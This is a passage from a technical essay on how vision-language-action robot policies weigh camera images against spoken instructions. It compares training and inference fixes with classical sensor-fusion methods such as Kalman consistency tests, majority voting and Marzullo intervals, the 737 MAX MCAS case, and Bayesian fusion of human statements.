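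The opposing image clearly pulled the arm away from the instruction but didn't take over completely, since the figure would then be close to zero. On average, the predicted movements had almost no relation to the instructed direction (a cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact opposite). Together with the 42% of episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task, this suggests that conflict can produce a muddled movement that follows neither input. For a robot arm, that may be worse than following either one, because a movement halfway between two objects reaches neither.

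Part of the preference for images could come from the vision-language models that VLAs start from. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five such models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. The models were right over 90% of the time with normal pictures, but only 18% to 56% of the time with recoloured ones. Answering from memory depended on 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads, the units that control which parts of the input a network draws on. Disabling these heads switched 68 to 96% of the correct answers to the colour in the picture. The test included PaliGemma, the model family that π0 starts from.

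In that experiment, though, the image conflicted with a remembered fact, not with a statement in the prompt. The cue-conflict study tested conflicts with the prompt on six vision-language models, using a picture of a marker on a ruled line and a sentence that gave the marker's position as a range. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the range. General models thus have no consistent bias towards images, and the robot data is probably the main reason the camera image overrides the instruction.

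### Sensitivity to words is not understanding

Rewording an instruction can ruin a VLA's performance, which would not happen if the model simply ignored language. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in all 50 runs when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate". "Fire up the stove" also worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked in 6% of runs. For a version of π0 that had already been trained on rephrased instructions, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points.

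Watts and Cui searched for such cases, so these effects are extreme rather than typical. They also didn't correct for testing 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5, about 21 of which should look significant by chance. But the difference between tasks is hard to attribute to chance. On tasks from the model's fine-tuning set, 44% of the pairs showed a large and significant difference, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is about what chance would give. Convoluted phrasing cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuning tasks and made no measurable difference on the others.

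These results are compatible with the vision shortcut. When one scene has many tasks, a model has to use the instruction, but it can treat the sentence as a label that selects a learned movement. A model that does this may fail on an unfamiliar paraphrase of an instruction it follows correctly. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Random sentences reduced success for all four models tested on LIBERO, but replacing a noun had only a limited effect on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, except in the Goal suite.

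A policy may understand part of an instruction even when its success rate doesn't show it. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) examines one policy on two tasks that differ only in the landmark that identifies which of two bowls to pick up. When the researchers replaced the landmark with a synonym, its meaning still affected which bowl the policy chose, but the arm didn't reliably finish the task. Success rate doesn't distinguish this failure from picking up the wrong bowl. Because the study covers only one policy and two tasks, it supports little beyond measuring object choice separately.

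Watts and Cui offer a practical remedy that doesn't change the policy. A language model writes ten to twenty rules based on which phrasings worked, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish". A vision-language model then uses the rules and an image of the scene to rewrite each new instruction. This raised π0's success rate by a relative 16 to 27% on tasks that weren't used to write the rules. However, rewriting could also hide a conflict between the instruction and the scene. If a user asks for a white bowl and the table has only a black one, the model might change the request to "black bowl". The robot would then follow an instruction that fits the scene but that the user didn't give.

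### Training the model to need the words

LangForce tries to remove the shortcut during training. It adds 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, to the input of the vision-language model. Only the model's output at these tokens goes to the module that produces movements.

The model can only draw on tokens that come earlier in the sequence, and Lian and colleagues exploit this by running it on two orderings of the same input:

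1. In the first ordering, the queries come after the image but before the instruction. They can't draw on the words, so the movement module learns p(a | o), the usual movement for the scene. The error from this step doesn't update the vision-language model, which would otherwise learn the shortcut.
2. In the second, the queries come after both the image and the instruction, and the model learns the full policy π(a | o, ℓ).
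3. A further term rewards the model when the queries help to predict the instruction beyond what the image predicts. In theory this term is log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o), which is zero when the movement says nothing about the instruction.

The complete training loss is

L = 0.7 · L(with words) + 0.3 · L(image only) − 0.1 · [log p(ℓ | o, queries) − log p(ℓ | o)]

When the robot is running, it uses only the second ordering, so the method adds no delay.

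The bracketed term doesn't quite match the theory. Lian and colleagues take its queries from the first ordering, where they depend only on the image and so can't contain anything about the demonstrated movement that isn't already in the image. The method also blocks the second logarithm from affecting training, so the term rewards predicting the instruction from the image and from queries computed from the image, which is close to the habit the method is supposed to break.

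The method still improves performance, though the Bayesian derivation doesn't fully explain the gains. Success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. On SimplerEnv, the queries alone brought success to 57.5%, the two orderings without the bracketed term brought it to 61.3%, and adding the term accounted for the rest. On a real arm sorting four kinds of vegetable, the method succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, against 71 for the same model without it. With a red block, a colour absent from the demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, against 2.

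Lin and colleagues instead removed the image for part of the training. They cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short movements, described each in words, and trained a model to produce the movement from the description and the robot's joint state. Mixing this with ordinary training raised average success on real tasks by 45 percentage points, to 83.3%. The baseline model had no robot pretraining, so some of the gain would have come from any pretraining.

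### Exaggerating the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance, from Fang and colleagues, works on a finished model. At each step it computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a(image only) + ω · [a(image and words) − a(image only)]

Suppose the usual object is 10 centimetres to the left and the requested one is 10 centimetres to the right. The model would move the arm 10 centimetres left from the image alone, but only 2 centimetres left when it also has the instruction. The instruction therefore shifts the movement 8 centimetres to the right, and ω multiplies that shift. The ordinary model has ω = 1. With ω = 1.5 the shift becomes 12 centimetres, and the arm moves 2 centimetres right, towards the requested object. With ω = 3 the arm moves 14 centimetres right and overshoots. Fang and colleagues found the same trade-off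 in practice and settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, since larger values made the arm clumsy.

The image-only movement can come from the same model with its instruction removed, or from a second model that never had instructions. Fang and colleagues tested both on the 50 valid but unusual tasks of LIBERO-CF. In the table, "Reached" means the gripper touched the object named in the instruction. All figures are percentages.

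| Model | Source of the image-only movement | Reached instructed object | Completed instructed task | Completed usual task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5 | Same model, instruction removed | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5 | Separate image-only model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No guidance | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Same model, instruction removed | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
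| OpenVLA-OFT | Separate image-only model | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

Guidance stopped the model from completing its usual task far more often than it got the model to complete the instructed one. With a separate image-only model, π0.5 completed the usual task 24.7 points less often but the instructed one only 8.5 points more often. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 37.6 and 1.7. The formula suggests that this happens because guidance can only amplify an understanding of the instruction that the model already has. If the words hardly change the movement, the bracket contains little except noise, and multiplying it by three makes the arm miss its usual target without sending it to the new one.

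On a real arm, guidance raised π0.5's rate of reaching the right object by 9.4 percentage points and its success rate by 17.2. It helped less with spatial words. When asked for the left of three identical cups, π0.5 went for the middle one, which was familiar from training, in 8 of 10 attempts, and guidance reduced that only to 7. With guidance, each batch of movements takes about 130 milliseconds to compute instead of 80, and the second model nearly doubles the memory required.

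Adding a few demonstrations of other tasks in the same scene may bring more improvement for the effort. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks, the model succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 attempts respectively without guidance, and in 8, 20 and 30 with it. The samples are small, but the improvement is consistent with the worked example, because when a scene has several possible tasks, the instruction is needed to identify the right one. Lian and colleagues also regard ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution, and their own method as a way to use existing data.

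### Moving attention between words

Zhang and colleagues adjust the network's attention. In each layer, a token draws on the other tokens according to a set of weights that sum to one. Some tokens, called attention sinks, collect a large share of the weight whatever they contain. The method, IGAR, finds them by looking for extreme values inside the network. It then picks out the attention heads that give the image at least 1% of their weight, provided that image sinks take no more than 40% of the image's share. In those heads it reduces the weight on text sinks to 60% of its original value and distributes what it has freed:

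freed weight = (1 − 0.6) × attention on text sinks

new weight on a word = old weight + freed weight × (the word's share of attention among non-sink text tokens)

Under these equations, the adjustment takes no attention away from the image, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a correction for the dominance of vision. Suppose a head gives 70% of its weight to the image, 20% to text sinks and 10% to the other words. After the adjustment, the image still has 70%, the sinks have 12% and the other words have 18%, so the total for text stays at 30%. The direct effect is to move attention from some text tokens to others, though the balance between image and text may shift in later layers because their inputs have changed. A word that had almost no attention before the adjustment also receives almost none of the freed weight.

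IGAR's most striking result is that, with a wrong preposition in the Goal suite, π0's rate of completing the original task fell from 76.4% to 36.4%, while its average success with normal instructions barely changed. However, π0 used a different version of the method, so this result isn't evidence for the equations. Zhang and colleagues call that version a "discrete contrastive formulation" and describe it only by two thresholds.

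The equations do apply to OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. With IGAR, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 58 to 70% of Goal suite runs with contradictory instructions, down from 90% or more, and normal instructions still worked. IGAR had little effect on π0.5. Its completion rate with the wrong preposition rose from 93.6% to 96.2%, and its success with normal instructions in the Object suite fell by four points. Even where IGAR works, it may be amplifying the model's response to a changed word's unfamiliarity rather than its meaning. Testing IGAR with a harmless synonym instead of a contradiction would help distinguish the two.

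Some evidence also suggests that attention is the wrong place to intervene. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran failed episodes from five models with added corrective advice, such as where to grip the object, and also with that advice reversed. The three general-purpose VLAs recovered 12.8% of their failures with the right advice and 11.8% with the reversed advice. LangForce, one of two models in the test designed to follow instructions better, recovered 5 of 84 failures with the right advice and 1 with the reversed advice, a difference that could easily be chance. Although the models differed widely in how much attention they gave the advice, their movements failed to reflect it.

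Changing the training data had a clearer effect. Park and colleagues described each stage of a demonstration separately instead of giving one instruction for the whole recording. Models trained on these descriptions moved the arm in the direction specified by a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for models trained on the original instructions and 50% expected by chance. Task success did not consistently improve.

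### More weight on language is not arbitration

LangForce and Counterfactual Action Guidance were tested on instructions that the robot should follow, where it makes sense to give language more weight. When the instruction is wrong, the same change can do harm. In the kettle example, it would make the robot more likely to treat a full kettle as empty. Giving language less weight would help there but would be a mistake if the sensor had drifted, so no fixed value of ω is right for both cases.

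No movement can satisfy the instruction about the white bowl, so exaggerating the instruction's effect pushes the arm away from the black bowl without directing it to another target. ICBench would count the resulting miss as an improvement.

Fang and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the guidance according to how strongly vision and language disagree. That would be more flexible, but the size of the disagreement doesn't show whether the instruction or the image is wrong. A valid request for an unusual object and a request for an object that doesn't exist can both shift the arm from its usual movement. To tell them apart, the robot has to check whether the object is there.

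The corrections are still useful, because a model whose movements don't depend on the word "white" can't act differently when there is no white bowl. Once its movements do depend on the instruction, the robot also needs an estimate of how much to trust each input, and an alternative to moving.

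## How do conventional systems settle disagreements between sensors?

Aircraft, chemical plants and industrial robots often have several sensors measuring the same quantity, and the sensors' readings never match exactly. Sensor fusion combines the readings into one estimate. Some methods weight each reading by its expected accuracy, and others discard a reading that is too far from the rest. Designers also decide in advance what the system should do when neither approach gives a usable answer.

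### Weighting readings by their accuracy

Suppose a robot measures the distance to a box with a depth camera and a laser. The camera reads 2.00 metres with a variance (the average squared error) of 0.04, and the laser reads 1.90 metres with a variance of 0.01. The usual method divides each reading by its variance, so the more accurate sensor counts for more:

estimate = (2.00/0.04 + 1.90/0.01) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.01) = 240/125 = 1.92 m

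variance of the estimate = 1/125 = 0.008

If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, no other weighted average has a smaller variance. But the formula can't reject a reading. If the camera malfunctioned and read 12 metres, the estimate would be 3.92 metres, and the formula would still give it a variance of 0.008, which means a typical error of 9 centimetres. The variance comes from the sensors' specifications and doesn't depend on how much the readings disagree.

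The Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking something that moves, applies this kind of weighting over time. It predicts the next reading from its last estimate and a model of the motion, and then moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the actual reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + sensor variance)

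Engineers commonly add a consistency test before this step. The test squares the gap between the reading and the prediction, and divides it by the variance that the gap should have, which is the sum of the two variances in K. If the filter predicts 1.50 metres, the sensor reads 1.90 and the gap's variance is 0.01, the ratio is

(1.90 − 1.50)² / 0.01 = 16

When the sensor and the motion model are sound and the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), this ratio exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time and reaches 16 about once in 16,000 readings. The filter therefore rejects the reading and keeps its prediction. Without the test, and with the prediction and the sensor equally uncertain, the filter would have estimated 1.70 metres, where there may be no box.

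Designers can choose a limit other than 3.84. At ten readings a second, that limit would reject a good reading every two seconds on average. This does little harm if the filter skips the reading, but would be intolerable if each rejection stopped the robot. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a fault that grows gradually. USAFA ECE's *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, course notes from the US Air Force Academy, includes an exercise in which a satellite signal's error grows by 3 metres a second and the gap's variance is 25 square metres. The error takes five seconds to trigger the test with a limit of 8.83, which allows about 0.3% false alarms, and 3.3 seconds with a limit of 4.0.

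The exercise assumes that none of the error gets into the estimate. In practice, each slightly wrong reading pulls the estimate towards it, so the next prediction contains part of the error and the gap stays small. Adding up the ratios over a longer window helps detect such errors. For 30 good readings, the ratios should total about 30 and exceed 43.8 only 5% of the time. If every reading had a ratio of 2, each would pass the test individually, but the total of 60 would fail.

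A large ratio shows that the reading and the prediction are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. If someone has pushed the box 40 centimetres away, the sensor is right, and a robot that rejects its readings will act on the box's old position. Waiting may not settle the question, because a sensor that has developed a constant error of 40 centimetres would also read 1.90 every time.

The false-alarm rates also depend on the Gaussian assumption, which *Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises* (2025) identifies as a limitation of conventional fault detection in real-world use. For example, a laser beam that passes through a glass door can produce an error of several metres, and such errors can occur far more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

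### Voting among three channels

A second sensor would reveal the constant error but wouldn't show which sensor has it. If one reads 1.50 metres and the other 1.90, at least one is wrong. If a third sensor reads 1.52, the reading of 1.90 is probably the faulty one, because one sensor failing is more likely than two failing and happening to agree.

For yes-or-no signals, a voter outputs the majority value. Measurements are seldom identical, so a voter usually takes the middle one, which here is 1.52 metres. The average would be 1.64 metres. If the faulty sensor read 190 metres instead, the average would rise to 64 metres, but the middle value would still be 1.52. A single faulty sensor cannot move the middle value outside the range of the two good readings.

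Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how much voting helps. Let R be the probability that one channel works for the whole of a mission. A system with three channels works if all three do (probability R³) or if exactly two do (probability 3R²(1 − R)), which gives

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.99, the voted system has a reliability of 0.9997, so it fails about once in 3,400 missions, compared with once in 100 for a single channel. Voting gives no benefit at R = 0.5 and lowers reliability below that. If three channels each work 40% of the time, the voted system works only 35% of the time, because the majority is usually wrong.

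The formula assumes a perfect voter, but Lyons and Vanderkulk also considered voters that can fail. Their example was a computer with only a 37% chance of surviving its mission. Triplicating the whole machine would have made it less reliable. Dividing it into 67 modules and triplicating each one, with voting circuits that are 99.9% reliable, would raise its chance of survival to 95%. About 1,000 modules would give the maximum of 98.8%, but the computer would then be six times its original size, and half of it would be voting circuits. Dividing it further would lower its reliability because more voters could fail.

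### Marzullo's intervals

Voting treats each reading as a single number, although every sensor has a margin of error. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) instead represents each reading as an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and outputs the interval between them.

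Take three sensors that report [8, 12], [11, 13] and [14, 15], of which at most one is faulty. The true value must then lie in at least two intervals. A program can find such points by sorting the endpoints and keeping a count, adding one where an interval begins and subtracting one where it ends:

| Endpoint | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
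| Intervals open afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The count reaches two only between 11 and 12, so the output is [11, 12]. The interval [14, 15] doesn't overlap it, so the third sensor must be faulty. If the designer had allowed for no faults, the method would have found no answer, proving that at least one sensor was wrong. Allowing for two faults would have given [8, 15], which is safe but not very informative.

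The answer can be wrong if more sensors are faulty than the method assumes. If the true value is 14.5, the first two sensors are both wrong, and the method excludes the true value and treats the one working sensor as faulty. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the output contains the true value if no more than f sensors are faulty, but the proof can't establish that this condition holds.

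Sometimes the method can't identify the faulty sensor. Suppose the third sensor reports [12.5, 15] instead. Its interval now overlaps the second sensor's between 12.5 and 13, while the first and second still overlap between 11 and 12. Either the first or the third sensor is wrong, so the method must output [11, 13] to cover both possibilities.

Rushby points out that this can make the output jump. As the third interval's lower end slides down past 13, the output suddenly widens from [11, 12] to [11, 13], and a controller that uses its midpoint could jerk the machine. Rushby also analyses an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier that avoids this jump. When one sensor may be faulty, it takes the second-highest lower end and the second-lowest upper end. This gives [11, 13] both before and after the shift, which means its interval before the shift is wider than the first method's.

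The number of sensors the method needs depends on how badly they can fail. If fewer than half are faulty, the output is no wider than at least one of the input intervals, but that interval could be a very wide one from a faulty sensor. If the third sensor reported [0, 100], for example, the output would be [8, 13], wider than either of the good readings. The designer can set a maximum width and discard any sensor that exceeds it. Otherwise, guaranteeing that the output is no wider than some working sensor's interval requires that fewer than a third of the sensors be faulty, so tolerating one fault takes four sensors instead of three.

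Intervals also make it easy to account for delay. If a camera image is a tenth of a second old and a person's hand can move at two metres a second, the program can widen the hand's interval by 20 centimetres on each side.

A designer must then decide what the machine should do when the interval extends across a safety limit. The same uncertain reading can justify one action and rule out another, depending on which mistake is worse. In Marzullo's chemical reactor examples, the relief valve should open if any pressure in the interval is above the maximum, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. The reactor should receive its catalyst only if every pressure in the interval is above the minimum.

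### The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm

In some systems, several computers each have a sensor and exchange readings. A faulty computer might send different values to different recipients. If one of five computers sends 0 to one neighbour and 100 to another, and both take a plain average of the five readings, their results will differ by 20 even if all the other readings are the same.

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm reduces this disagreement. It starts like Marzullo's method but outputs a single number as well as an interval. Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, work through a case with five sensors, one of them faulty, in which one unit has collected, in order of their lower ends, [0, 3.2], [0.8, 2.8], [1.4, 4.6], [1.5, 4.5] and [2.7, 6.7]. The algorithm has three steps:

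1. Divide the line at every endpoint, and count how many intervals cover each piece.
2. Keep the pieces that at least four intervals cover. These are 1.5 to 2.7 (four intervals), 2.7 to 2.8 (five) and 2.8 to 3.2 (four).
3. Average the midpoints of these pieces, weighting each by its count.

estimate = (4 × 2.10 + 5 × 2.75 + 4 × 3.00) / 13 = 2.63

The interval is [1.5, 3.2], the same as Marzullo's. The weighting has moved the estimate from the interval's midpoint, 2.35, towards the region where all five sensors agree. But the weights don't depend on the width of each piece, and here the narrowest piece has the largest weight.

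Ao and colleagues, including Brooks and Iyengar, derive a limit on how far apart two working units' answers can be. For five sensors and one fault, this limit is about 31% lower than the one for Marzullo's method. The two methods produce the same intervals, so the gain must come from comparing single estimates instead of interval endpoints.

The table shows how many sensors each method needs.

| Method | To tolerate one fault | To tolerate two faults |
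|---|---|---|
| Middle value | 3 | 5 |
| Marzullo, with a known maximum width | 3 | 5 |
| Marzullo, with no maximum width | 4 | 7 |
| Brooks–Iyengar | 4 | 7 |

### When one cause disables several sensors

All these methods require readings of the same quantity, or of quantities that a known law can convert into it. Marzullo notes that a pressure gauge can stand in for a thermometer because the gas law relates pressure to temperature. The designer must also know the distribution or maximum size of the errors in advance. These requirements make it doubtful that an instruction could serve as another sensor channel.

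The reliability calculation also assumes that channels fail independently. Real channels often share a power supply, a software bug or exposure to the same glare, and one such cause can disable them all, which is called a common-cause failure. Lecture notes from Florida State University describe the simplest case, in which two of three modules fail identically and outvote the one that still works.

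Suppose each channel has R = 0.99 and 5% of its failures are of a kind that hits all three channels together. The probability of a shared failure is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

Each channel's remaining probability of failure is 0.0095, and the probability that at least two channels fail separately is

3 × 0.0095² − 2 × 0.0095³ ≈ 0.00027

Shared failures contribute nearly twice as much to the system's failure probability as independent failures do, although only one in twenty channel failures is shared. The total probability is about 0.00077, so voting makes the system 13 times less likely to fail than a single channel. If all failures were independent, it would be 34 times less likely to fail.

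With five channels, separate failures almost vanish, but the shared 0.0005 remains, so adding channels can never make the system more than 20 times better than one channel. Better sensors don't raise that limit if 5% of their failures are still shared. The 5% is illustrative, and the real share is hard to measure because shared failures are rare.

Designers reduce shared failures by using different kinds of sensors. Bright sunlight can mislead three identical infrared sensors in the same way, but it is much less likely to mislead an infrared sensor, an ultrasonic sensor and a bumper switch together. However, different kinds of sensors disagree more even when they all work, so the comparison needs a wider tolerance and misses small faults.

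### Detecting a fault, finding it and falling back

Detecting a fault, identifying the faulty sensor and deciding how to respond are separate tasks, and a system can manage one without the others. Two sensors are enough to detect a fault, but identifying the faulty one takes more information. This can come from a third sensor of the same kind, from a sensor's own electronics, which may report a broken wire, or from a model of the motion, which may rule out one of the readings.

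According to USAFA ECE, a navigation system that receives signals from many satellites can also isolate a fault by running several Kalman filters side by side, each leaving out a different satellite. If one satellite's signal is wrong, only the filter that omits it will keep passing the consistency test. If two are wrong, this method fails and the system needs filters that leave out pairs.

The extra filters also provide a more realistic margin of error. A Kalman filter calculates its variance from its model, so the variance stays small even when an undetected fault corrupts the estimate. Safety-critical navigation therefore takes its error bound from the whole set of filters, which still includes one that the bad signal hasn't affected.

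Once the system has found the faulty sensor, it can ignore it or give it less weight, and can readmit it after a period of normal readings. If it can't tell which sensor is faulty, it needs a fallback that works without that information. For many machines, this is a safe state such as standing still with the power off. For example, a machine might have two channels that fail independently, each with R = 0.99, and stop whenever they disagree. Exactly one channel fails in 1.98% of missions, so the machine stops about twice as often as a single channel would fail. It can act on a wrong reading only if both channels fail in a matching way, and both fail in 0.01% of missions. For a press or a robot arm, the added safety is often worth the extra stops. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers need another fallback.

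### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a flight-control function called MCAS relied on only one of them. MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle was high, to make the aircraft handle as regulations required. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that wrong data from one sensor had activated MCAS.

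A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The sensor's electrical circuit worked, so the aircraft's computers labelled its readings valid. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. When a pilot countered this with the electric trim switch, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display.

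The pilots were, in effect, the fallback. On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, but the next crew did not manage this. Indonesia's investigators, whose findings the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, concluded that the design relied on wrong assumptions about how crews would respond. They also found that relying on one sensor met all certification requirements because the assessment used those same assumptions.

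Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light, without trying to work out which sensor is right. The aircraft can do without MCAS because the function matters only in unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall. The threshold is a compromise, like the limit in the Kalman test. It must allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage but still catch an error large enough to trigger MCAS wrongly.

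When the two sensors differ by less than that, the software takes the middle value among their current readings and its own previous output. This dampens swings in a reading without requiring a third sensor. However, the previous output isn't independent evidence, since it came from the same two sensors.

If a circuit fails in a way the electronics can detect, the software ignores the affected sensor and MCAS continues with the other one. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. But sensor failures are not always independent. If a repair shop miscalibrated both sensors by the same amount, their readings would agree and the comparison would miss the error. The new maintenance rules address part of this risk by requiring an independent check after each sensor repair and a test of both sensors before an aircraft returned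 to service. The FAA also found that some of the stabiliser's wires ran so close together that one short circuit could have affected several of them, and Boeing rerouted them in 12 places.

Other changes limit the harm from a wrong reading that gets past the comparison. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle rises above its threshold, and it must stop before the pilots lose the ability to hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. These limits don't depend on identifying the faulty sensor, and they apply even if both sensors are wrong.

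## Can an instruction be fused or voted on like a sensor reading?

A robot can fuse the factual claims in an instruction with its sensor readings, but it can't fuse the instruction's goal. It can weigh the claim that the kettle is empty against a force reading if someone knows how often each is wrong, but "put it on the shelf" states what to do, so there is no reading to weigh it against. Voting is harder to apply, because a robot often has only one person instructing it and one relevant sensor.

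### People as sensors

Roboticists have fused people's statements with sensor readings for more than a decade, mostly to help robots find things. Ahmed, Sample and Campbell (2013), in *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human–Robot Collaboration*, concluded from searches with a real robot that people can be "highly informative sensors" if the software models their statements properly. In an earlier search, described in *Categorical Soft Data Fusion via Variational Bayesian Importance Sampling* (Ahmed, Sample and colleagues, 2011), a robot looked for five traffic cones hidden behind walls in an indoor area of 5 by 10.5 metres. A person at a computer could see a small part of the area directly and received pictures from the robot's camera once a second. The person used menus to send messages of the form "something is near the wall" or "nothing is behind the wall". The robot used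 these messages only to update its estimate of where the cones were, and it drove to the most probable spot.

Bayes' rule combines the two sources and treats them alike. Let x be the unknown, such as a cone's position, z a sensor reading and s a statement:

p(x | z) ∝ p(z | x) · p(x)

p(x | z, s) ∝ p(s | x) · p(x | z)

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities of all possible values of x add up to one. The likelihood, p(s | x), is the probability that a person would say s if x were the case. The second line also assumes that, for any given x, the sensor's errors and the speaker's errors are unrelated.

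Ahmed and colleagues model the likelihood with a softmax function, which gives each available phrase a score that depends on x and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose an object is d metres from a door, and the scores are 0 for "next to the door", d − 1 for "near the door" and 2d − 5 for "far from the door". At two metres, the function predicts that people will say "near" 67% of the time, "next to" 24% and "far from" 9%. At six metres, "far from" rises to 88%. A statement therefore makes some positions more probable than others, but never fixes the position exactly.

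In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) learned these likelihoods from people instead of writing them by hand. They showed 56 crowdworkers maps of Bangkok and Washington with a marked location, and asked whether phrases such as "in front of" or "next to" described its position relative to a building. They then trained a neural network to predict from the map the share of people who would accept a phrase, rather than the majority answer, because that share is the probability the method uses. Its predictions on maps it hadn't seen were about as good as those of expert-designed rules.

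They then ran 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag. A person watched through security cameras and typed sentences, while the robot searched with a detector that was right 80% of the time within 25 metres. The robot needed 1,054 steps on average to find the bag when it used both its own sensors and the person's statements, compared with 2,021 with its sensors alone and 1,804 with the statements alone. Every search that used both succeeded within 4,043 steps, whereas searches with sensors alone took up to 8,300, and some with statements alone hadn't succeeded after 10,000.

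In these searches, the software marked the bag on the speaker's map whenever a security camera covered it, so the speaker's statements were vague but seldom false. Sitdhipol and colleagues also removed clearly mistaken answers from the crowdworker data. Their likelihood therefore describes how loosely people use "in front of", but not how often people are mistaken about where the bag is.

### The kettle in numbers

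The kettle needs a likelihood that does include mistakes. All the numbers here are illustrative. Before anyone speaks or lifts anything, the kettle is equally likely to be empty or full. The speaker calls it "empty" with probability 0.95 if it is empty and 0.10 if it is full. The force sensor reads "heavy" with probability 0.02 if the kettle is empty and 0.97 if it is full. The speaker says "empty" and the sensor reads "heavy":

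empty: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0095

full: 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.97 = 0.0485

p(empty) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0485) ≈ 16%

The statement favours "empty" by 9.5 to 1, and the reading favours "full" by 48.5 to 1, so the kettle is probably full. The table shows that small changes in the assumptions have large effects.

| Assumption changed | Probability that the kettle is empty |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The sensor reads "heavy" for 5% of empty kettles instead of 2% | 33% |
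| The speaker has just looked, and would call a full kettle "empty" only 1% of the time | 66% |
| The speaker calls this kettle "empty" out of habit, whatever is in it | 2% |

The words and the reading are the same in every row. Fusion replaces the question of which source to believe with a question about error rates, which helps only if someone can measure them. An engineer can measure the sensor's error rate by lifting an empty kettle a thousand times and counting the false readings. That count has to cover everything that makes an empty kettle seem heavy, including sensor faults, a snagged cable or a wrong figure for the kettle's own weight. Nobody has comparable data on how often the speaker is wrong.

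### What happens when the error rate is wrong

If a likelihood makes no allowance for mistakes, one sentence can override what the robot had already learned. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues' earlier paper, the robot believes that an object is about 9 metres west of a landmark, with a variance of 8. A person then says the object is nearby to the east. The updated belief is centred 2.1 metres east with a variance of 1.0, so the robot is more certain than before even though the statement contradicted its earlier belief.

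Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, measured the damage in a simulated survey of Mars. A rover had 250 time steps to find four rock specimens, with help from a simulated astronaut whose sightings were false 10% of the time when they came from the rover's camera and 20% of the time when they came from a drone's. They ran each method 20 times:

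| How the rover used the astronaut's statements | Runs that found all four | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0 | 2.4 |
| Believed all of them | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gave each a fixed weight | 14 | 3.4 |
| Estimated whether each was false, then kept only the likeliest explanation | 5 | 2.15 |
| Estimated whether each was false, and kept all explanations in proportion | 19 | 3.95 |

The version of the rover that believed everything the astronaut said did worse than having no astronaut, partly because the astronaut often named a mineral without saying which of two specimens they meant, and the rover applied the sighting to both.

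The best method blends two beliefs:

new belief = γ × (belief before the statement) + (1 − γ) × (belief if the statement is true)

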